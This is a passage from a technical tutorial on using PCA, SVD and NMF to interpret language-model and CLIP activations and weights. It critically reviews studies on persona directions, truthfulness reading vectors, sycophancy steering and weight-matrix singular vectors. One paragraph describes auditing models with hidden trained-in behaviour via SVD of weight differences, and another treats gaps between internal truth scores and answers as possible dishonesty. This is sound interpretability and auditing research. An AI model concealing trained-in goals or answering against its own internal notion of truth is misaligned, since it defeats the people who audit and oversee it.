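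The choice of characters could also have produced PC1. A list with many fantastical beings will have a lot of variance between those beings and office workers. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits instead of characters, PC1 again had traits expected of an assistant at one end (conscientious, methodical, calm) and discouraged ones at the other (flippant, mercurial, bitter). This makes it less likely that PC1 was an artifact of the character list, although the same language model helped write both lists.

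For a language model, researchers can also interpret a component by finding the tokens it favours. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Multiplying a component by the same matrix shows which tokens it would favour if it reached the output unchanged, and multiplying its negative shows the tokens favoured by the opposite direction. Researchers call this the logit lens. It works best for late layers, because many later layers still transform the information from an early one. For MLP activations, the component first has to be multiplied by the layer's output weights. Even a random direction produces a ranking of tokens, so the rankings of a few random directions are a useful comparison.

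The remaining method is to correlate each column of C with known properties of the samples, such as topic, language or position in the text. Lee's comparison of PC1 with row norms, described earlier, is an example. With 50 components and 20 properties there are 1,000 correlations, and some will be strong by chance, so the strongest ones need to be confirmed on new samples.

### When PC1 ignores the difference of interest

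Researchers often hope that PC1 will separate two particular classes, such as true and false statements. Suppose two equally large classes in a two-dimensional activation space have means at (0,1) and (0,−1). Within each class, the variance is 9 along the horizontal axis, which might reflect the topic of the statement, and 0.25 along the vertical axis, where the classes differ.

The vertical axis separates the classes well. Their means are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, so if the activations are normally distributed, the sign of the vertical value identifies the class about 98% of the time. Over both classes together, the variance is 9 horizontally and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 vertically. The 1 is the variance p(1 − p)s² added by a feature of strength s = 2 that is present in a fraction p = 1/2 of the samples. PC1 is therefore the horizontal axis, which holds 88% of the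 variance but contains no information about the class, because both classes have the same distribution along it. The means would need to be more than about 5.9 apart for PC1 to be the vertical axis.

PC1 sometimes coincides with the contrast. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave four families of language models questions that call for reasoning, such as maths problems, and questions that call for recall, such as the capital of a country. They subtracted the average last-token activation for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions. PC1 of the activations for all the questions together captured most of this difference. For two models, they also compared each question's position along the difference with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. The rank correlations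 were 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B.

The two kinds of question also differed in subject and format, which could have enlarged the gap between the averages. Hong and colleagues argue against a superficial explanation because the same direction separated the two kinds across subjects, formats and languages. Either way, PC1 matched the contrast because the gap was large compared with the other variation in this collection of questions, which PCA does not guarantee.

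With labelled samples, you can measure this before relying on a direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared distance between the class means by the sum of the two classes' total variances. In the example, this ratio is 4/(9.25 + 9.25), or about 0.22. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's preferences. In artificial activations with a known feature direction, it also closely tracked how well the difference between the means recovered that direction. They steered with this difference, not with PC1. Because the finding is a correlation, it supports using the ratio as a warning sign but does not establish why steering fails.

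### Differences between pairs

If the unwanted variation comes from the topic, one remedy is to collect statements in pairs that share a topic and differ in class, and to run PCA on the differences. In the two-class example, random pairing would not help. The horizontal values of the two statements would be independent, and their difference would have a variance of 9 + 9 = 18. Suppose instead that careful matching cancels most of this and leaves a variance of 1. Vertically, the differences have an average of 2 and a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so their average square is 4.5. PCA on the matched differences now finds the class axis, provided that it does not centre them:

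| Rows of the matrix | Horizontal | Vertical (class) | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples, centred | 9 | 1.25 | Horizontal |
| Random differences, not centred | 18 | 4.5 | Horizontal |
| Matched differences, not centred | 1 | 4.5 | Class |
| Matched differences, centred | 1 | 0.5 | Horizontal |
| Matched differences, half of them reversed, centred | 1 | 4.5 | Class |

The mistake in the fourth row is easy to make because standard PCA software centres the data automatically. All the differences point from one class to the other, so their average is the direction the researcher wants. Centring subtracts that average and leaves only the variation around it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The average of the differences equals that vector, but centring makes every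 row zero, so PCA can't recover it.

PCA can still find the class axis after centring if some pairs show the contrast more strongly than others, because the differences then vary in length along that axis. But this variation won't necessarily be larger than the variation in other directions.

Reversing half of the differences solves the problem (last row) because their average is then close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. *EasySteer* instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, which leaves half the difference and its negative, so the average is always exactly zero. It can also run PCA on the plain differences, but the result then depends on whether the PCA step centres them.

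When the classes have labels, subtracting one class mean from the other is simpler than either remedy. In the example this gives (0,2), even without pairs. Pairing still makes the estimate more precise. With 100 unpaired samples per class, the horizontal part of the difference would typically be off by about 0.42, tilting the direction by 12 degrees. With 100 matched pairs, the error would be about 0.1 and the tilt 3 degrees.

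### Reading vectors for truth and honesty

Zou and colleagues popularized PCA on activation differences for language models in *Representation Engineering* (2023). To find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, they used a template to ask the model how much of the concept each statement contained, and recorded the last token's activation. They paired the activations, subtracted one from the other in each pair, and called PC1 of the differences a "reading vector". The dot product of this vector with a new activation gives a score for the concept. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough.

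For concepts such as truth, they paired statements without using labels, so some differences pointed towards truth and others away from it. For functions such as honesty, they compared a prompt asking for honest behaviour with one asking for dishonest behaviour. These differences all point the same way, so they reversed every second one. Both procedures avoid the centring problem.

The researchers tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. Three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32% accuracy when they took the answer the model gave the highest probability. Choosing the answer with the highest score on the reading vector gave averages between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the vector. Asking the model to describe how true each answer was gave 47%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, however, one of the three reading vectors did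 slightly worse than asking (49.6% against 50.3%).

The method is only partly unsupervised. PCA did not use labels, but Zou and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign of the vector. They interpret the gap between the reading vector's scores and the model's answers as dishonesty, meaning that the model has an internal notion of truth and departs from it. The scores show that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. It could fail to use it without being dishonest.

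The steering results also suggest that a direction can be good for detecting a property but poor for changing it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a reading vector for honesty to the activations raised the TruthfulQA score only from 31.0% to 34.1%. Adding the difference in activations between an honest and a dishonest prompt, recomputed for every input, raised it to 47.9%. The comparison with the scores above is indirect because Zou and colleagues extracted this reading vector from general instructions, not from truthfulness questions.

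They also ran PCA on the activations for descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant situations. PC1 explained far more variance than the next nine components, which they took to suggest that the model separates pleasant from unpleasant situations. Residual streams often have a dominant PC1 that has little to do with content, so a dominant PC1 alone is weak evidence of that separation. Their classification tests with labelled situations are more convincing.

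Lu and colleagues also had to choose between PC1 and a difference of averages. They defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over the fully played characters. In the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71, which still allows an angle of almost 45 degrees. The two directions worked about equally well for steering. They recommend the difference of averages for other models, because PC1 may not be related to the Assistant there.

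### Components for sycophancy

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps many components instead of one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. In both prompts of a pair, the user favours an answer and the text ends by choosing option A. Option A is the user's answer in one prompt, and in the other it is the answer the model gives when no user states an opinion. Both prompts therefore end with the same words, so the difference in activations should come from whether the model is agreeing with the user.

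They subtracted the average difference and ran SVD on the rest, as in the fourth row of the table above. The subtraction removes the part of sycophancy that all the pairs share, so the component directions describe how the pairs differ from one another. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy consists of several separable behaviours, which is a reason to look for more than one direction. But the pairs also differ in the subject of the question and the wording of the options, and PCA does not separate these differences from differences in sycophancy.

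To choose k, they tried 50, 100, 150 and 200 components in several layers. For each sample, they calculated the share of the activation's squared length that lay within the span of the components, and they kept the settings at which this share best separated sycophantic from honest samples. They chose 100 components for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 150 for Gemma 2 9B. Since 200 centred differences span at most 199 dimensions, 100 components are about half of the maximum, and many of them probably come from the part of the spectrum where individual directions are unstable.

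Chen and colleagues used the components to steer by rescaling activations. They multiplied the part of each activation in the subspace spanned by the components by β² and the rest by β. This avoids the sign problem, because reversing a component changes nothing, but the method also does not push activations specifically towards honesty or sycophancy. Raising β usually made the answers more honest, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between β and the honesty rate. With a less suitable number of components, the correlation fell to 0.09. They report this effect but make no claim about its mechanism. Repeating the experiment with random subspaces of the same dimension would help show how much the effect depends on the components that PCA found.

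They also applied the logit lens to the top ten components of each model. The tokens at what they call the positive ends were about analysis and fact, such as "reasoning", "rationale", "formally" and "false". The negative ends mixed words of agreement ("indeed", "truly", "correct", "sure") with rare code fragments such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown", which have no obvious connection to sycophancy. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so pooling the positive ends of different components and models is meaningful only if their signs have first been aligned. Chen and colleagues conclude that the components contain noise as well as sycophancy. The code fragments may also come from the logit lens itself, since rare tokens can score highly on unrelated directions. Applying the lens to random directions in the same layer would show whether "MockMvc" appears there too.

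## Applying SVD to weight matrices

Much of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of learned weights, and SVD can decompose these matrices directly, without running the model. Because the weights are the same for every input, the resulting components don't depend on which texts or images someone collected for the analysis, as components found in activations do.

Let x be an activation vector, written as a row, and let W be a weight matrix, so that the output is xW. If W = UΣVᵀ, where U has columns u₁, u₂, … and V has columns v₁, v₂, …, then

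xW = σ₁(x·u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x·u₂)v₂ + …

Each term is a small operation. The layer takes the dot product of the input with uᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds that amount of vᵢ to the output. So uᵢ is a direction the layer reads, vᵢ is a direction it writes, and σᵢ is the gain between them. (Papers that write activations as columns swap the roles of U and V.)

This decomposition is closely related to PCA. Suppose the inputs X had equal size in every direction, so that XᵀX = cI for some number c. Then the outputs XW would satisfy

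(XW)ᵀ(XW) = WᵀXᵀXW = cWᵀW = cVΣ²Vᵀ

and the write directions would be the uncentred principal components of the outputs. Real activations are nothing like this, since a single direction can hold over 90% of their variance. The gains describe what the layer would do to an input from any direction, including directions that no real input contains.

### The matrices inside a transformer

An attention head has four weight matrices that work in pairs. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much each token attends to the others. Before scaling and normalisation, the score that token i gives to token j is

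(xᵢW_Q)(xⱼW_K)ᵀ = xᵢ(W_QW_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ

The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies. If aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, the head adds this vector to the residual stream at token i:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(W_VW_O)

The products in brackets are the query-key matrix and the value-output matrix. Decomposing the products makes sense because the four separate matrices are partly arbitrary. W_V maps each token to a short vector (64 numbers in GPT-2) that only this head uses, and W_O maps it back to the residual stream. Because of the rotation ambiguity, replacing W_V with W_V R and W_O with R⁻¹W_O can change the singular vectors of both matrices, but it leaves their product and therefore the head's output the same.

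The value-output and query-key products are both d by d matrices with rank at most 64, so each has at most 64 pairs of singular directions with nonzero gain. Each pair from the value-output matrix consists of a direction the head reads from the residual stream and a direction it writes to it. A pair (u, v) from the query-key matrix raises the attention score when the attending token contains u and the attended token contains v, but it writes nothing to the residual stream.

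The MLP also has two matrices, an input matrix that maps the residual stream to the hidden neurons and an output matrix that maps the hidden neurons back. They can't be combined because a non-linear function separates them. In the residual stream, the SVD of the input matrix gives only read directions, and the SVD of the output matrix gives only write directions. The other singular vectors of each matrix are patterns across hidden neurons, which the non-linear function can change.

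### Reading singular vectors as words

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the AI safety company Conjecture, popularised this approach for language models in a 2022 post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a value-output matrix or one of the two MLP matrices, and compute its SVD.
2. Take the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream, starting with the largest gain.
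3. Apply the logit lens to each vector, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix to score every token.
4. Read the highest-scoring tokens and look for a common theme. Then do the same for the negative of the vector, because SVD does not fix the sign.

In one late attention head of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the second singular vector produced words about writing, the third and fourth produced words about recordings, and later vectors produced words about journals and Twitter. Another head's vectors mostly produced the names of countries and cities, but one produced words about computer operating systems. Some heads produced nothing recognisable.

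The vector with the largest gain was usually one of the least informative. Its top tokens were typically the most common words, and its bottom tokens were the rarest. Davis Brown reported something similar in convolutional image networks. In VGG-16, the top singular direction of several layers responded to a texture like fur or hair, which appears in many image classes.

Millidge and Black claim that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable, but the two counts they describe covered fewer vectors per layer. For the first, they labelled the top 40 directions of every MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Medium by hand, 960 in all, and accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The accepted share rose almost steadily from early layers to late ones. For the second, they asked GPT-3 to label the top 30 directions of each MLP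 layer in three sizes of GPT-2, and used another prompt to check the labels. The accepted share rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones.

The two counts differ on how interpretability varies with a direction's position. By hand, the first direction was usually meaningless, the middle ones were the clearest, and later ones were worse. GPT-3 labelled about the same share as interpretable at every position. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency, and warn that GPT-3 tended to invent meanings for meaningless lists. The checking prompt also had problems. One of its worked examples accepted as correct the judgment that a list containing "balloon", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA" had no shared meaning. Both counts rise with depth, so that trend is more reliable than any particular percentage. It might partly reflect the logit lens, which works better for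 late layers.

Even when a singular vector's top tokens are easy to interpret, they leave out much of the vector. Millidge and Black converted the top tokens of a singular vector back into a direction and found that its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5, which means it accounts for about a quarter of the original's squared length.

The procedure failed on query-key matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that these matrices mostly handle syntax and position, which lists of words can't show. A head that attends to the previous token, for instance, does so whatever that token is.

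### Would random directions look as tidy?

The unembedding matrix places related words close together, so even a random direction might produce a list of words with a theme. Millidge and Black checked this by applying their procedure to matrices of random Gaussian numbers, whose singular vectors point in random directions. They found no semantic structure, which is good evidence that the themes come from the trained weights and not from the unembedding matrix alone. But they reported this as an observation, without a count. They could have measured how often a person or GPT-3 finds a theme where there is none by mixing random directions with the real ones and having them all labelled without revealing which were which.

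A stricter control would randomly rotate a trained head's 64 write directions among themselves and label the results. The write directions of a value-output matrix span at most 64 dimensions, and Millidge and Black found that many heads have a broad theme, such as places. Any direction in such a head's write space might therefore produce place names. The head would then be interpretable, but its singular vectors would be no better than other directions in that space. The Gaussian matrices do not test for this, because their singular vectors come from the whole residual stream.

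A commenter on the post raised a related doubt. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents, applies SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It also produces dimensions with recognisable themes. Such themes can therefore arise from simple statistics about which words occur together, and finding them in a weight matrix does not show how the network computes with them.

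Another commenter objected that the plotted gains for one head all looked close to either 10 or 0. Equal gains would make the individual directions arbitrary, as equal eigenvalues do in PCA. The authors replied that the scale of the plot had hidden the differences, and that the 64 gains fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6. This only partly answers the objection, because if the gains start near 10 and fall by equal proportions, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before. A fixed set of weights has no sampling error, but a little more training could still mix neighbouring directions.

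SVD also can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix. If a head's weight matrix has rank 64 and the head handles 200 features in superposition, SVD can return at most 64 directions to describe them. Millidge and Black accepted this limit and suggested that a singular vector might then represent a useful average of several similar features.

They also tested whether the labels predict behaviour. They removed a "fire" direction from one attention head in a late layer and gave the model a prompt whose expected next word was "fire". The probability of "fire" fell much further than when they removed other directions, and it rose when they removed an "ice" direction from the same head. These results support the labels, but the edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they attribute to similar processing in many other layers.

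### Two mechanisms in one matrix

Suppose a layer contains two mechanisms. One reads f1 = (2,1)/√5 and writes e1 = (1,0), and the other reads f2 = (1,2)/√5 and writes e2 = (0,1). These are the two features from the earlier example, scaled to length 1. The output is (x·f1, x·f2), so the weight matrix is

W = (1/√5) × [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its SVD is:

| Singular direction | Reads | Writes | Gain |
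|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1)/√2, proportional to f1 + f2 | (1,1)/√2, proportional to e1 + e2 | 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 |
| 2 | (1,−1)/√2, proportional to f1 − f2 | (1,−1)/√2, proportional to e1 − e2 | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |

Neither row is one of the mechanisms. Both mechanisms contribute equally to each singular direction, just as both features contributed to each principal component.

The vocabulary procedure could make this hard to notice. If e1 promotes words about fire and e2 promotes words about ice, the first singular vector promotes both. The second promotes fire words at one end and ice words at the other, so a reader might conclude that the layer has a single temperature scale. Millidge and Black found such a fire–ice pair, and think the model may store opposites along one line because they seldom occur together. They may be right, but two separate mechanisms could produce the same pair. If a layer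 has many mechanisms whose write directions overlap, its first singular vector will also tend to lie along the part they share, which might be why that vector so often yields only common words.

The correct description depends on whether the inputs contain f1 and f2 as separate features and whether later layers use e1 and e2 separately. We can't determine this from W alone, because a layer built from the two singular directions would have exactly the same W as a layer built from f1 and f2.

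SVD would recover the mechanisms if their read directions were orthogonal, their write directions were orthogonal and their gains differed. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) point out that several studies had assumed, without sound justification, that singular vectors align with features. They built a toy model with an attention head, proved conditions under which its singular vectors align with features, and derived predictions that they confirmed in GPT-2 and Pythia. They note that several features can align with singular vectors only if the features are nearly orthogonal, a condition the two mechanisms above would not meet. Their results suggest that features within a trained head sometimes do meet it, provided that activations are sums of linear features, as they assume.

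Weights can also be decomposed without requiring orthogonality. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* describes a method that learns to split the weights into simple parts, only a small fraction of which are needed to explain the model's behaviour on any one input. The method uses sparsity as its criterion, as an SAE does, and requires data.

### Small gains can matter

It is tempting to read the directions with the largest gains and ignore the rest. By squared size, the second direction in the example is only 10% of W, since 0.2/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.1. Removing it has the following effect:

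| Input | Output of W | Output without direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | (1, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| f2 | (0.8, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) |

The direction with the larger singular value captures what f1 and f2 have in common. Everything that distinguishes them lies along the direction with the smaller singular value, so removing that direction makes the layer produce the same output for both features.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 Small. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, studied how it completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". They decomposed the value-output matrix of every head and measured how much of each read direction was present in the head's input, averaged over masculine and feminine prompts. Multiplying the difference between the two averages by the gain shows how differently the head writes along that direction in the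 two cases. Five of their directions are:

| Direction | Top tokens | Gain | Average for "he" | Average for "she" | Gain × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7, 1st | herself, her, hers | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.42 |
| Layer 10, head 9, 1st | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.46 |
| Layer 9, head 7, 2nd | his, he, himself | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.04 |
| Layer 11, head 8, 7th | his, him, he | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 3.56 |
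| Layer 6, head 3, 31st | they, them, their | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.38 |

The first direction does little to decide between "he" and "she", because its input is almost the same for men and women, so it promotes feminine words in both cases. The next direction has less than half the gain but affects that choice about 20 times as much. Someone with only the weights would probably still pick the first as the model's gender direction, because it has by far the largest gain and its list of tokens is obviously feminine.

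### Finding the directions a task uses

Ahmad and colleagues identified the important singular directions by training masks. They decomposed the query-key and value-output matrices of every head and both matrices of every MLP layer, and gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. They then froze the model's weights and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while penalising large mask values.

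In most of these matrices, masking a direction does not set it to zero. The direction instead receives activations from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version with a different answer. A mask close to zero therefore means that the direction does not need to distinguish the real prompt from the altered one. It may still contribute something that both prompts require. (For query-key matrices, a low mask does remove the direction.)

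The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, the model chooses a pronoun. In the second, indirect object identification, it reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to answer "Mary". In the third, it completes a phrase like "from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first. The table shows the share of directions with masks above 0.01 and the KL divergence, which measures how far the masked model's probabilities depart from the original model's and is zero if they are identical.

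| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not reported | Not reported | 33% |

The pronoun result is strong. For indirect objects, accuracy falls by nine percentage points. For years, the exact-match rate is 33%, which is hard to call preserving the behaviour, although that task has many correct answers. Ahmad and colleagues say that their directions did much better than random ones or those with the largest gains, but they give no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the result depends on choosing the right singular directions, or on using singular directions at all. Training masks on a randomly rotated basis for each matrix would show how much using singular directions matters.

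They also found singular directions that a person can describe in the query-key matrices, where Millidge and Black's method had failed. This required data, because they calculated how much each direction added to the attention scores in real prompts instead of projecting the singular vectors onto the vocabulary. In head 6 of layer 9, the top direction gave the first token a score 20 to 25 times larger than any other token's, consistent with the strong attention to first tokens that accompanies massive activations. The seventh direction separated names, which scored +3.52 on average, from verbs such as "went" and "gave", which averaged −4.44. The 28th gave higher scores to names, especially at their first mention, and received a mask of 0.97, higher than the other two.

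A direction can have a clear description even if the model does not rely on it. On the task with years, one direction in head 1 of layer 9 gave its highest score to the final year token in 91% of prompts, but its mask was 0.00003. Another direction did so in 82% of prompts and had a mask of 1. Several directions in this head tend to score the same token highest, so some may be redundant.

Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on pronoun predictions. They replaced the amount of each gender direction in a prompt with its average for the opposite gender, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. At the directions' natural gains, this changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the gains raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times the natural gains both were 100%. The paper calls the reversal perfect,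 but this is true only with amplification. The directions can control the choice of pronoun, but at their normal strength they explain only part of how the model arrives at "she". Testing equally large changes along random directions would show how much of the amplified effect is specific to the gender directions.

MLP weights have been tested less in this way. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, treat each singular direction of an MLP matrix as a detector of an input pattern joined to an effector that influences the output, and measure its direct contribution to a prediction. On the GPT-2 family, they report finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network, such as SAEs. This speed is an advantage, particularly for a first look at a model. They also argue that SVD is more faithful because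 it works with the original weights. But exactness is no reason to prefer the singular directions, because the two mechanisms in the example also added up exactly to their weight matrix.

### Attention heads in an image model

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) applies SVD to CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared space. The paper decomposes the value-output matrices of the 64 heads in the last four layers of CLIP's image network, which gives 64 singular directions per head. Because text shares the same space, the method can compare each write direction with phrases instead of single tokens.

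One method represents each direction as a non-negative combination of a few phrases from a large dictionary. It adds one phrase at a time, choosing phrases that match the part of the direction not yet explained and resemble those already chosen. For one direction it selected "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and for another "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have little in common except the idea of a pair.

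A language model rated these descriptions as coherent, but the algorithm rewards similar phrases, so it would tend to produce a coherent description even if a direction mixed several concepts. For a better test, Gentile and colleagues checked whether the descriptions preserve what the directions do. They replaced the singular vectors in the last layer with versions rebuilt from the phrases, and the model's classification accuracy barely changed. They also collected the images closest to each direction, and a second model generally rated these as matching the descriptions.

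The most convincing evidence comes from editing the model. Waterbirds is a dataset that places birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat, which misleads classifiers that rely on the background. A language model read the descriptions and picked out the directions related to backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set their gains to zero:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
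|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the same number of random directions slightly harmed the model, so the descriptions identified directions that carry background information. But removing entire heads, chosen by an earlier method that uses activations, gave most of the same improvement. The gain from removing singular directions was only 0.9 percentage points larger overall and 2.6 points larger on the worst group.

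Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a classification task and weakening the others raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage point on three datasets. Suppressing directions associated with nudity and violence raised the rate at which unsafe text queries retrieved safe images from 29.3% to only 29.5%, compared with 46.3% for a version of CLIP trained specifically for this purpose.

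### Decomposing a change in the weights

SVD can also show what fine-tuning has changed. If W_before and W_after are the same matrix before and after fine-tuning, the singular vectors of W_after − W_before show which input directions the layer now treats differently and which output directions change as a result. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to classify flowers, pets and birds. The singular vectors of each value-output matrix barely changed, but most singular vectors of the difference matched the new subject. They included "alpine flowers" for flowers, and "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" for pets. Subtracting the old weights removes what the matrix already encoded, which would otherwise dominate the decomposition.

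Applying SVD to weight differences could help people find hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reduces each weight difference to its single largest singular direction and tests the method on models from AuditBench, a collection built for practising this kind of investigation. The method succeeded 85–98% of the time on models fine-tuned on synthetic documents, but only 18–38% of the time, close to the baseline, on models trained on transcripts. The post suggests that the two kinds of training change the weights in geometrically different ways. One direction may be enough to capture the changes from synthetic documents, while the changes from transcripts may depend on directions that the truncation discards.

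## Factorising activations with NMF

PCA and SVD choose directions at right angles, and in the two-neuron example they returned f1 + f2 and f1 − f2 instead of f1 and f2. NMF drops the right angles and restricts the signs. Given an activation matrix X with no negative entries, it solves

minimise ‖X − CD‖² subject to C ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and each inequality applies to every entry. By the Eckart–Young theorem, NMF can never have a lower error than an uncentred SVD with the same number of components. A person who chooses NMF accepts a fit that is usually worse, in the hope that the components will mean more.

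### The multiplicative updates

The standard algorithm comes from Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. It starts from positive matrices C and D and alternates between two updates:

Cᵢⱼ ← Cᵢⱼ × (XDᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (CDDᵀ)ᵢⱼ

Dⱼₘ ← Dⱼₘ × (CᵀX)ⱼₘ / (CᵀCD)ⱼₘ

In the first update, the numerator is the dot product of sample i with component j, and the denominator is the dot product of the sample's current reconstruction with the same component. If the reconstruction has too little of component j, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows, while too much makes it shrink. The second update adjusts the entries of the components in the same way.

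Sample 1 of the two-neuron example is (2,1). If the components are fixed at f1 = (2,1) and f2 = (1,2) and both coefficients start at 1, the reconstruction is (3,3). The sample's dot products with f1 and f2 are 5 and 4, and the reconstruction's are both 9. The update multiplies each coefficient by the sample's dot product divided by the reconstruction's, so the coefficients become 5/9 and 4/9. The new reconstruction is about (1.56,1.44), and the squared error falls from 5 to about 0.4.

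The updates keep every entry non-negative because they only multiply and divide non-negative numbers. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a step from each entry, which can make the entry negative. Lee and Seung show that their rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, equal to Cᵢⱼ/(CDDᵀ)ᵢⱼ in the first update. With these step sizes, the subtraction simplifies to a multiplication.

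These steps never increase the error, though this isn't obvious because they are not small. The proof constructs a simpler function that equals the error at the current coefficients and is at least as large everywhere else. The update moves the coefficients to the minimum of that function. The error there is at most the function's value, which is at most the error before the update.

### No guarantee of the best fit

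The error can settle at a poor value even if it never rises. With D fixed, finding the best C is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the same holds for D with C fixed. Finding C and D together is not a convex problem. For example, if the product cd should equal 1, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both exact solutions, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), gives about 1.56. An algorithm that starts between two good solutions may end up at either one, and in larger problems some local minima have higher error than others.

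Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explains that NMF is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that solves every case quickly is very unlikely to exist. One method for exact factorisations takes a number of operations that grows roughly as (nd) to the power k², which is about 10¹⁰⁰ for a matrix of n = 100 samples by d = 100 neurons and k = 5 components.

Lee and Seung's updates multiply each entry by a factor, so an entry that reaches zero stays at zero, even if raising it would reduce the error. For this reason, Gillis disputes their claim that the updates are guaranteed to converge to a locally optimal factorisation. One repair is to reset such an entry to a small positive number, and another is to keep every entry above a small minimum.

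The multiplicative updates are also slow. In the example with sample 1, the correct coefficients are 1 and 0. After 100 updates the second is still about 0.02, and it takes more than 200 to reach 0.01. Hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS) solves for one component's coefficients at a time, holding the others fixed, and replaces any negative values with zero. Starting from the same coefficients, it brings the second below 0.01 in eleven rounds. Gillis compared several algorithms on a set of face images and a set of documents, using the same ten random starts for each, and HALS found the best solutions in the time allowed. Someone who stops the multiplicative updates when the error seems to level off may be interpreting components that are still changing.

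### Initialisation, restarts and rank

The simplest method fills C and D with random numbers between 0 and 1. Another clusters the samples and uses the cluster centres as the initial components. A third starts from the SVD. It splits each singular component into a positive part and a negative part, and keeps the larger part with the matching coefficients. This gives the same starting point every time, but it puts exact zeros in both matrices, which multiplicative updates cannot change. With HALS, if the starting product CD is much larger than X, the first round can set whole components to zero, so Gillis advises rescaling the starting matrices.

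None of these starts guarantees how low the final error will be. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result with the lowest error. This helps when some solutions fit worse than others, but it doesn't help choose between solutions that fit equally well.

Gillis lists three ways to choose the rank k: trial and error, finding the point where the singular values of X level off, and expert knowledge. Expert knowledge works well in remote sensing, where a geologist may know roughly how many materials are on the ground, but nobody knows how many features a network layer has. Setting k very high doesn't avoid the choice, because once k equals the number of neurons, NMF can reach zero error by returning the neurons themselves as components, with the original activations as coefficients. Plain NMF therefore doesn't favour features in superposition, which outnumber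 the neurons, over this trivial solution. Finding them would require a further criterion, such as sparsity.

### Why non-negativity helps

Several separate mechanisms make NMF's components easier to read than PCA's.

The components can't cancel. PCA can add a large amount of one component and subtract most of it with another, so a component may contain a pattern that no sample shows. In NMF every contribution adds. If the fit is exact, then for every sample i, component j and neuron m,

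cᵢⱼdⱼₘ ≤ xᵢₘ

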